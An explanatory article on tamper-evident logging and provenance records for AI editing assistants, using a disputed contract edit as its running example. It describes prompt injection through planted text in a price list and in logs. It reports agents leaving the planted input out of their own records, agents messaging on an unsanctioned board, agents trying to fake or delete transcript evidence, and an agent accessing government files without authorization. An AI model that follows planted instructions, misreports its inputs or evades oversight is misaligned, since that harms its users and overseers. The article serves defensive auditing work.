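  "new_text_found_in": ["in-2"],
  "generated_by_model": {"basis": ["in-2"]},
  "document_text": {"before": "sha256:e3a7...", "after": "sha256:5d12..."},
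  "approval": {"time": "2026-03-03T09:20:47Z", "by": "purchasing@wholesaler.example",
               "action": "accept all", "edits": 40, "this_edit_displayed": false,
               "screen": "sha256:b60e..."}
}
```

The tool keeps the full text of the request and the inputs in a separate store, and also uses each hash to look up the matching text. The `inputs` list also serves as the binding table, because it connects `in-2` to one exact version of the price list.

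An expert can use the `after` hash to rebut the suggestion that call 17 failed and the manager typed the number. The expert takes the stored text from just before the call, makes the replacement and checks that the result has the same hash.

The tool's software fills in `new_text_found_in` by searching the inputs for the new number. Only the `basis` comes from the model, and the record labels it as such. Here both fields point to the price list. If they differed, the investigator would know to look more closely.

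The policy decision, "allow", shows that the edit was technically permitted, not that anyone authorized it. The approval entry helps the manager because it shows that they accepted forty edits without this one being on the screen. It is still unclear whether the assistant followed an instruction in the footer or copied the number by mistake.

The manager's approval came almost seven minutes after the call. A real tool should add the approval as a second entry with the same event ID, so that it never has to reopen the first entry.

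### How much space it takes

With full-length hashes, this record takes about 2 KB. Allowing 4 KB leaves room for longer lists of inputs. Someone who accepts 200 assistant edits a day, 250 working days a year, would produce 50,000 records, or about 200 MB. Five hundred such users would produce about 100 GB a year.

These figures exclude the stored text, which could take far more space. If the tool saved a fresh 100 KB copy of its inputs with every edit, each user would add 5 GB a year. Saving each distinct text once, under its hash, avoids most of this duplication. A user who brought in ten new 100 KB texts a day would then add only 250 MB a year.

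### Why the model should not write the record

The surrounding software carries out each edit and can compare the document before and after, while the model only receives text describing the result. The model also reads material from outsiders, who could plant an instruction to omit something from the log.

Models keep poor records even without such an instruction. In 18 of the 64 banking cases that Yun and colleagues analyzed, the agent left out the required list of inputs. In a separate set of 54 runs with planted text, they counted four qualifying incidents. In all four, the agent's list for the first harmful action omitted the record that contained the planted text, so an investigator relying on that list would have missed the attack. Two of the agents had cited the record earlier. All four incidents involved one model and one task, so the omission rate could differ with other models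 or tasks.

Bindschaedler and colleagues put their recorder between the agent and its tools, where it logs each call without relying on the model. A developer can test whether the recorder logs every call much more easily than they can test a model's own account. The recorder can still miss actions that don't pass through it. Goli describes an investigation in which METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board during an OpenAI evaluation. A recorder that covered only the approved tools could have missed such messages. The editing tool should therefore block any route that its recorder doesn't cover.

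### Log text can contain an attack

A good record preserves the planted text, so an assistant that reads the record can be compromised too. If the wholesaler asked an assistant to search the price list and transcript for the cause, the assistant could follow instructions planted there, as the agent did in the GhostJacking demonstration.

If outside text is stored as a properly encoded JSON value, software that reads the log won't parse it as a new entry. However, a language model could still follow instructions in the text. Labelling the text as untrusted may help, but limiting what the model can do is safer. An assistant that analyzes logs should work on a copy, without permission to edit files, send messages or change settings. It can start with the structured fields and open the stored text only when it needs to.

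### Existing formats

Developers don't have to invent every field themselves. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is a general format for describing where data came from. It deals with entities, such as files; activities, such as edits; and agents, which can be people or software. In simplified form, call 17 might look like this:

```
used(call_17, price_list, 2026-03-03T09:14:02)
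wasGeneratedBy(agreement_after, call_17, 2026-03-03T09:14:02)
wasAssociatedWith(call_17, assistant, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(assistant, purchasing_manager, call_17)
```

In PROV, somebody has to state each derivation separately, with `wasDerivedFrom`, because PROV doesn't assume that a result derives from everything an activity used. This suits an assistant that reads ten files and copies from one. A developer would have to add fields for the policy decision and what the approver saw on screen.

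CASE is a format for exchanging digital evidence. Yun and colleagues explain that it can represent digital traces, the relationships between them and the history of their forensic processing. CASE is therefore most useful after the edit, when an examiner exports the log and needs to record who extracted it and with which program.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, is the closest of these formats to an assistant's everyday logs. It records each operation as a "span" with a start and an end. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a span can represent a call to a model that produces a response or requests a tool call. Other fields record the agent's name and version, and the arguments and results of its tool calls. TinyFish argues in a commentary that these fields are more useful to a developer looking for a fault than to an auditor, because they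 identify the software but not who authorized it or under what constraints.

The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41 and reports that the conventions still had "Development" status in May. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so someone searching logs from before and after the change has to look for both. Companies often keep only a sample of their spans to save money. A sample is enough to show that a service has become slow, but it may not include call 17.

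NIST's work focuses on identity and permission. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how agents could log their actions and intentions verifiably, and how to connect those actions to a person's authorization. The proposed project would also track where prompts and other inputs come from. It would build on standards such as OAuth, which lets a user give software limited permissions, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs identities that other systems can check.

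The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Kotz summarizes comments from two industry coalitions, which asked for durable logs that distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did. NIST has published a summary of the responses, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, is still soliciting comments and does not yet offer a practice guide. (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of AI.)

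For now, a developer could record tool calls with OpenTelemetry and sources with PROV, then add fields for approvals and text hashes. Agent Trace, Cursor's draft format, could label the resulting lines in a code project.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Several laws already require some logging, but none of those below would normally apply to the packaging agreement.

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires | How long |
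|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | High-risk AI systems | Automatic logs of relevant events | At least six months |
| 21 CFR Part 11 (US) | Electronic records that food and drug rules require | A time-stamped audit trail that doesn't hide earlier entries | As long as the record itself |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 (US) | Broker-dealers' records | Unalterable storage, or an audit trail that can recreate the original | Mostly three or six years |
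| HIPAA Security Rule (US) | Systems with electronic health information | A way to record and examine activity | No specific period for activity logs |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organizations that use the systems. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed the rules for the main list of high-risk uses by sixteen months. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products that already need EU safety checks apply from 2 August 2028.

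The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their intended purpose, so using an editing assistant on an important contract doesn't make it high-risk. The listed purposes include selecting job applicants, assessing people's credit and helping judges interpret the law. An assistant sold for scoring job applications would therefore be high-risk, but one that only improves the wording of a recruiter's finished notes might qualify for an exemption. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 mostly describes what the logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring operation, and specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems.

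Technical standards should supply more detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging, had reached its final draft and that a European counterpart had entered public consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of May 2027. The ISO/IEC consultation draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists user requests, their outcomes, potential attacks and human oversight among the events that should trigger a log entry. It has no separate heading for tool calls or document changes, though an edit could count as the outcome of a request.

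The two US rules on regulated records come closer to the field list, because both deal with changes to a record. Part 11 requires an audit trail with the date and time of any operator action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. A signed record must also show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The Food and Drug Administration has said since 2003 that it will enforce the audit-trail requirement selectively, although other rules may still require one. Neither Part 11 nor the SEC rule requires a record of what an AI assistant had read before it made a change, so a broker's audit trail could name the employee and allow the original to be recreated without showing what caused the change.

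Under HIPAA, the organization largely decides what the log contains. Medical software can use the Provenance format, which builds on PROV and is part of FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data. If an assistant changed a dose in a patient's notes, a record in that format could list the software and the clinician it was working for separately, provided the developer filled in both.

A company outside these regulated fields has to get the record through its contract with the vendor. The wholesaler could require the fields in the table, an export format and a retention period before it lets staff use the assistant to edit agreements.

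### Cost, staff privacy and confidentiality

According to the ISO/IEC draft, logging adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down. The delay seems small for document editing. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, or roughly a hundredth of a second for 200 edits. Building the recorder and controlling access to what it collects would be a much greater burden than the delay.

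Staff have better grounds for objecting. A complete record would show what the manager needed help with, how quickly they approved edits and when they stopped working. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania partly because its courts had upheld an engineer's dismissal without establishing whether he knew in advance how far his employer would monitor his messages. German works councils, which represent employees, have a say over technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. A Hamburg labour court refused in January 2024 to stop a company's staff from using ChatGPT, partly because they used private accounts that the employer could not inspect. An employer that could read its editing tool's log couldn't rely on that reasoning.

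But the record may also be the manager's best defence, because without it the evidence could show only that the manager's account changed the number. The company should tell staff what the tool records, open the records only for a defined incident and ban their use in performance reviews. Requiring a second person to approve each search would make these limits easier to enforce.

The stored text can expose confidential information to people who have no access to the original files. Hashes don't always conceal it, because some values are easy to guess. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can quickly hash them one by one until it finds a match. The tool should encrypt short values such as the old and new numbers in the sample record.

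Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event under its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only three keys. But their system derives those keys from a key for the whole batch, so a court order forcing the company to hand over the batch key would expose every event in the batch. Deleting one event's key doesn't erase the event either, because anyone with the batch key can derive the deleted key again. The researchers don't claim that destroying keys would satisfy European data protection law.

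Goli suggests collecting less data about low-risk agents, such as those that summarize public documents, than about those that can move money or modify records. This would be less intrusive, but an agent in a harmless-looking session can save a planted instruction to memory, and that instruction can affect a contract weeks later. A reasonable middle ground is to keep hashes and origins for every input, and full text only for sessions that change contracts, payments or official records.

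Short retention periods protect privacy but can end before anyone notices a problem. In an incident Goli describes, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, and the agency responsible was not notified until 10 September. Logs kept for 30 days would have been deleted by then. For contracts, the tool could follow Part 11 and keep the short record for as long as the document, but delete the full inputs after a year unless there is a legal hold. If a dispute began later, the record would still show that the new account number came from the price list. An instruction elsewhere in that file would be lost unless the supplier still had a copy. The wholesaler could check that copy by extracting its text in the same way and comparing the hashes.

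## Protecting the records from alteration

The record of tool call 17 would settle much of the wholesaler's dispute, so somebody may want to change it. An attacker who took over the assistant could edit both the log and the agreement if the assistant had permission to write to both. An intruder with full control of the computer, one of the wholesaler's administrators or the vendor that stores the transcript could do the same. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that AI agents attempted to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence in the OpenAI incident covered by METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

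File permissions make the records harder to alter, but they don't help an investigator find out whether someone with permission altered them. Anyone with enough access can also change a tamper-evident log, but a later check can detect the change.

### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the assistant's log has these three entries, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

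```
no.  previous  content                                   hash
1    0000      09:13:48  request: tidy the headings      a3f1
2    a3f1      09:14:02  call_17: 20417735 -> 58830162   7c0e
3    7c0e      09:20:47  manager accepts 40 edits        d952
```

The hash of entry *i* covers its number, its content and the previous hash:

```
h(i) = H( i, content(i), h(i−1) )
```

An administrator who wants to blame the manager rewrites the second entry as "manager types 58830162". Its hash changes from 7c0e to, say, 15b8. The third entry still contains 7c0e, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

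A careful administrator would therefore update the third entry too. With 15b8 as its previous hash, its own hash becomes 4e77, and the chain is valid again. A reader can detect the forgery from the hashes only by knowing that the last one used to be d952, so somebody outside the administrator's control needs to have kept a copy of it. That copy is also needed to detect whether the third entry has been deleted, because a log that stops after the second entry is still a valid chain.

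### Proving one entry among a million

Long chains are awkward to check. To prove that the second entry belongs to a log of a million, the wholesaler would have to supply a hash for almost every later entry, or about 32 MB. A Merkle tree makes the proof much smaller by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of the results, until one hash is left. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* gives an example with four records:

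```
                    H = hash(C, G)
          C = hash(A, B)      G = hash(D, F)
          A         B         D         F
       record 1  record 2  record 3  record 4
```

Someone with a trusted copy of H needs only A and G to check record 2. They hash the record to get B, combine A and B to get C, and combine C and G. If the result is H, the record was in the tree.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof that an entry is in it, so a log of about a million (2^20) records needs a proof of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Because the proof contains only hashes of the other entries, a vendor can prove one customer's entry without handing over anyone else's.

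*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) applied this idea to logs kept by an untrusted party. For a log of 80 million events, its proof took 3 KB, whereas a hash chain might need 800 MB. The prototype could add more than 1,750 events and answer more than 8,000 checks per second.

The log also needs a way to prove that today's version still begins with everything in yesterday's. Otherwise, its keeper could build a new hash tree every day, each valid but with a different past. These proofs protect the log only if someone asks for them. If the keeper knows that nobody will ever check a particular top hash, it can falsify the entries under it.

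The same design lets a company delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. An editing tool could use it when deleting old inputs.

### Limiting what an intruder can rewrite

A log has forward integrity if someone who breaks in at 10:00 can't change an entry written at 09:14 without detection. The usual method is to change a secret key after every entry. The software calculates a tag for each entry, which is a hash that depends on both the entry and the current key. It then derives the next key and erases the old one. An intruder finds only the latest key and can't calculate the earlier keys from it. An auditor who kept the starting key somewhere else can recalculate every tag to check for changes.

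*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a logging system that runs inside Linux and makes tampering detectable. It logs system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as opening or writing to a file. In one earlier system, KennyLoggings, the tags were readable, so an intruder could delete the most recent entries and restore an older tag that matched the shortened log. Nitro encrypts the tags it saves. The researchers simulated two known attacks 20 times each, and Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the entries that remained intact.

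Nitro also reduces the number of log entries dropped when a logger is busy. In stress tests, an earlier tamper-evident system called QuickLog2 lost 31–98% of its log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. Adding Nitro's cryptography to an existing fast logger resulted in losses of 10–52%. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performed 10–25 times better than other systems under stress and 2–10 times better in everyday use.

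Any of these loggers could handle forty edits to a contract. A log of system calls could reveal that a script changed the contract without going through the editing tool's recorder, but a busy computer makes so many system calls that the logger may drop some. If it drops the relevant ones, an investigator could mistake the overload for deliberate deletion.

Changing the keys protects only the entries from before the break-in. Nitro also relies on the software erasing the old keys and on the computer regularly sending its log to a trusted machine. That machine can use write-once storage, which accepts new entries but refuses changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with such storage enough for internal audits. However, Crosby and Wallach point out that the security of write-only appliances depends on their working correctly. An administrator who controls both the log and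 the storage might be able to reconfigure the storage, so someone else should administer it.

A witness outside the company needs only the latest top hash. The wholesaler could email the hash to its accountant every evening without revealing anything about its contracts.

Certificate Transparency does something similar for the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. It puts them into public logs, where anyone can look for improper ones. *Right to History* (2026) proposes applying the idea to AI agents' actions and notes that Certificate Transparency already protects billions of certificates. Companies won't want to publish their contract edits, so they would have to keep the entries private and publish only the hashes.

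### Receipts with a shared secret or a signature

The software that runs an assistant's tools can issue a receipt for each call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes receipts that contain an ID, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, and the time. The software signs each receipt with an HMAC, a keyed hash like Nitro's tags. The model never receives the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen. Checking a response against its receipts takes less than 15 milliseconds.

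Basu writes that changing the number of results recorded in a receipt would invalidate the seal, but the published formula leaves that field out, so someone could change the number without invalidating the seal. An investigator could still detect the change by counting the results in the stored output, because the seal covers the output's hash.

In a dispute between companies, the larger problem is that the same key both makes and checks receipts. If the vendor holds it, the vendor can replace the receipt for call 17 with one that shows no change to the account number, and the false receipt will pass the check. Giving the wholesaler the key would let it check the receipts but also forge them. A judge could not tell from the seal which company had made a receipt.

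With a public-key signature, the vendor signs each receipt with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't create one. The vendor can still sign a false receipt later, but a customer who saved the original can show a court two contradictory receipts signed by the vendor. The tool should therefore send each receipt to the customer at the time of the edit.

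The customer must get the public key from a separate source. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) explains that a key stored next to a signature can't authenticate it, since an attacker could replace both.

Beshane's prototype signs a receipt for each policy decision, such as whether to allow a tool call. The receipt also shows whether the computer had finished saving the record to disk. If the tool makes the edit before then, a crash can leave the agreement changed with no record of the change.

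With four requests running at once, waiting for the disk raised the median time per request from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut capacity from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. With one request at a time, the wait was about 4 milliseconds, so forty edits in a row would take less than a fifth of a second longer, which is easily acceptable in a document editor.

### Tests on agents and chat histories

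The Agent Flight Recorder combines several of these methods. It links events in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 events, and anchors the result by publishing a hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. To test it, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With anchoring too |
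|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 9 of 10 detected | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap the order | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork the history | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash. The Merkle trees caught these changes, but only because the last of the 10,000 events completed a group of 100. In a live log, the newest event will usually be in an unfinished group, which has no tree yet.

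A fork is a second version of the history with its own valid hashes, like the careful administrator's. Nothing inside the forged log shows that it is forged, so only the anchored hashes exposed the forks. None of the tests produced a false alarm.

The recorder used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. The median delay was tiny, but preparing a blockchain transaction at the end of a group of events took up to about 30 milliseconds. *AuditWeave* (2026) shows why relative increases can mislead. Its integrity checks multiplied the processing needed to record events by 93, yet it could still record about 44,600 events a second on one processor core.

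Chat histories don't fit neatly into a single hash chain because users regenerate answers, edit old prompts and delete conversations. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each branch of a conversation its own hash chain. Merkle trees combine the branches into one hash for the conversation, and the conversations into one hash for the account. The user's device and the server both sign the account hash. When a user deletes a conversation, the system replaces its hash with a deletion marker tied to the old state, so the deletion leaves a trace.

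A dishonest server might show the manager's laptop one history and the manager's phone another. In VCT, the devices compare their signed account hashes directly. If the server has given them incompatible histories, its signatures are evidence that it did so.

In tests without a network, most operations took 0.26–0.31 milliseconds on a nearly empty account and about 7 milliseconds with 100 conversations. With realistic messages and 20 conversations, most updates took about 9 milliseconds, and the hashes and signatures added only 0.9% to the stored text. The prototype passed all its security tests, but Xing and colleagues designed those tests themselves.

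VCT would protect the record of what the manager asked better than the record of the edit. It authenticates questions, answers and details of attached files, so a developer would have to extend it to cover tool calls. The second signature comes from the user's device, so an intruder who controlled the manager's laptop might be able to produce it.

### Does the anchor need a blockchain?

A hash anchored on a blockchain proves that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time. Brömme warns that it doesn't prove when the recorded event happened, who caused it or whether the record is true. Fees and network delays can also change the order in which hashes appear on the blockchain, so each entry needs its own sequence number to show the order of the agents' actions. Brömme proposes anchoring important events individually, such as approvals and calls to external tools, and routine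 ones in batches. The paper doesn't measure the design's speed or security.

A timestamping service can provide much the same proof without a blockchain. The wholesaler sends it a hash, and the service signs the hash and the time and returns them. Both sides in a dispute have to trust that service.

According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the advantage of a public blockchain is that the parties don't have to agree on a trusted intermediary beforehand. A hash stored there also survives if the company that ran the recorder goes out of business. But anyone checking the hash still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and somebody must have kept the record itself, because the hash alone proves only that some log existed. The researchers compared blockchains with timestamping services only in theory.

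Anchoring 100,000 events in groups of 100 would cost an estimated $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a network built on top of it. These estimates combine measured usage with assumed prices.

The groups also affect security, because an intruder can rewrite events that the recorder has not yet anchored. The study assumed one event per second, which fills a group in 100 seconds. Someone who accepts 200 edits a day would take half a working day to fill one. An editing tool should therefore anchor its log on a schedule. At the same prices, anchoring every hour would cost about $20 a year on the cheaper network and about $60,000 a year on the main one.

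A timestamping service is the better choice for the wholesaler and its vendor because they already have a contract and can name a service in it, or two in case one closes. A blockchain makes more sense when the parties have no earlier relationship, such as when one company's agent passes a task to another company's agent.

### What the hashes and signatures can't prove

None of these systems proves that the software logged every event. A gap in the numbering can reveal that someone removed an entry. But if a script changed clause 9 without going through the recorder, the chain will still be unbroken, though the document hashes might reveal the change.

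Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder's gateway to the tools on protected hardware that can prove which program it is running. An outsider could then check that nobody had replaced the program. They haven't built this, and they acknowledge it would make bypassing the recorder harder but not impossible.

An entry can also be false when it is written. If an intruder makes the software record that the manager typed the number, the chain will preserve that false entry just as it would a true one. Similarly, a tool that returns wrong data still gets a valid receipt for it.

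A valid signature shows that someone used the right key, but the key may have been stolen. Keeping the key in special hardware makes it harder to copy, although an intruder who controls the signing software may be able to sign records without a copy. Independent timestamps limit the damage because a thief can't get one dated before the theft. After a theft, investigators should work out the earliest date it could have happened and give much more weight to records with independent timestamps from before that date.

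### Which protection exposes which attacker

| Attacker | Possible alteration | What would expose it | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who controls the assistant through planted text | Invents a tool result or tells the assistant to edit the log | Receipts from software outside the model, made with a key the model can't read | Actions that bypass that software |
| Outsider who takes over the computer | Rewrites or deletes entries from before the break-in | Keys that change after every entry, or copies already in write-once storage | False entries made after the break-in |
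| The wholesaler's administrator | Rewrites the log and recalculates every hash | An earlier top hash held by the accountant or a timestamping service | Changes made before the hash left the company |
| The assistant's vendor | Signs a different history after the dispute begins | Signed receipts the customer saved at the time, or an independent timestamp | Edits the vendor never logged |
| Administrator and vendor together | Replace both companies' copies | A top hash held by a witness neither controls | Anything they falsified before the witness received the hash |
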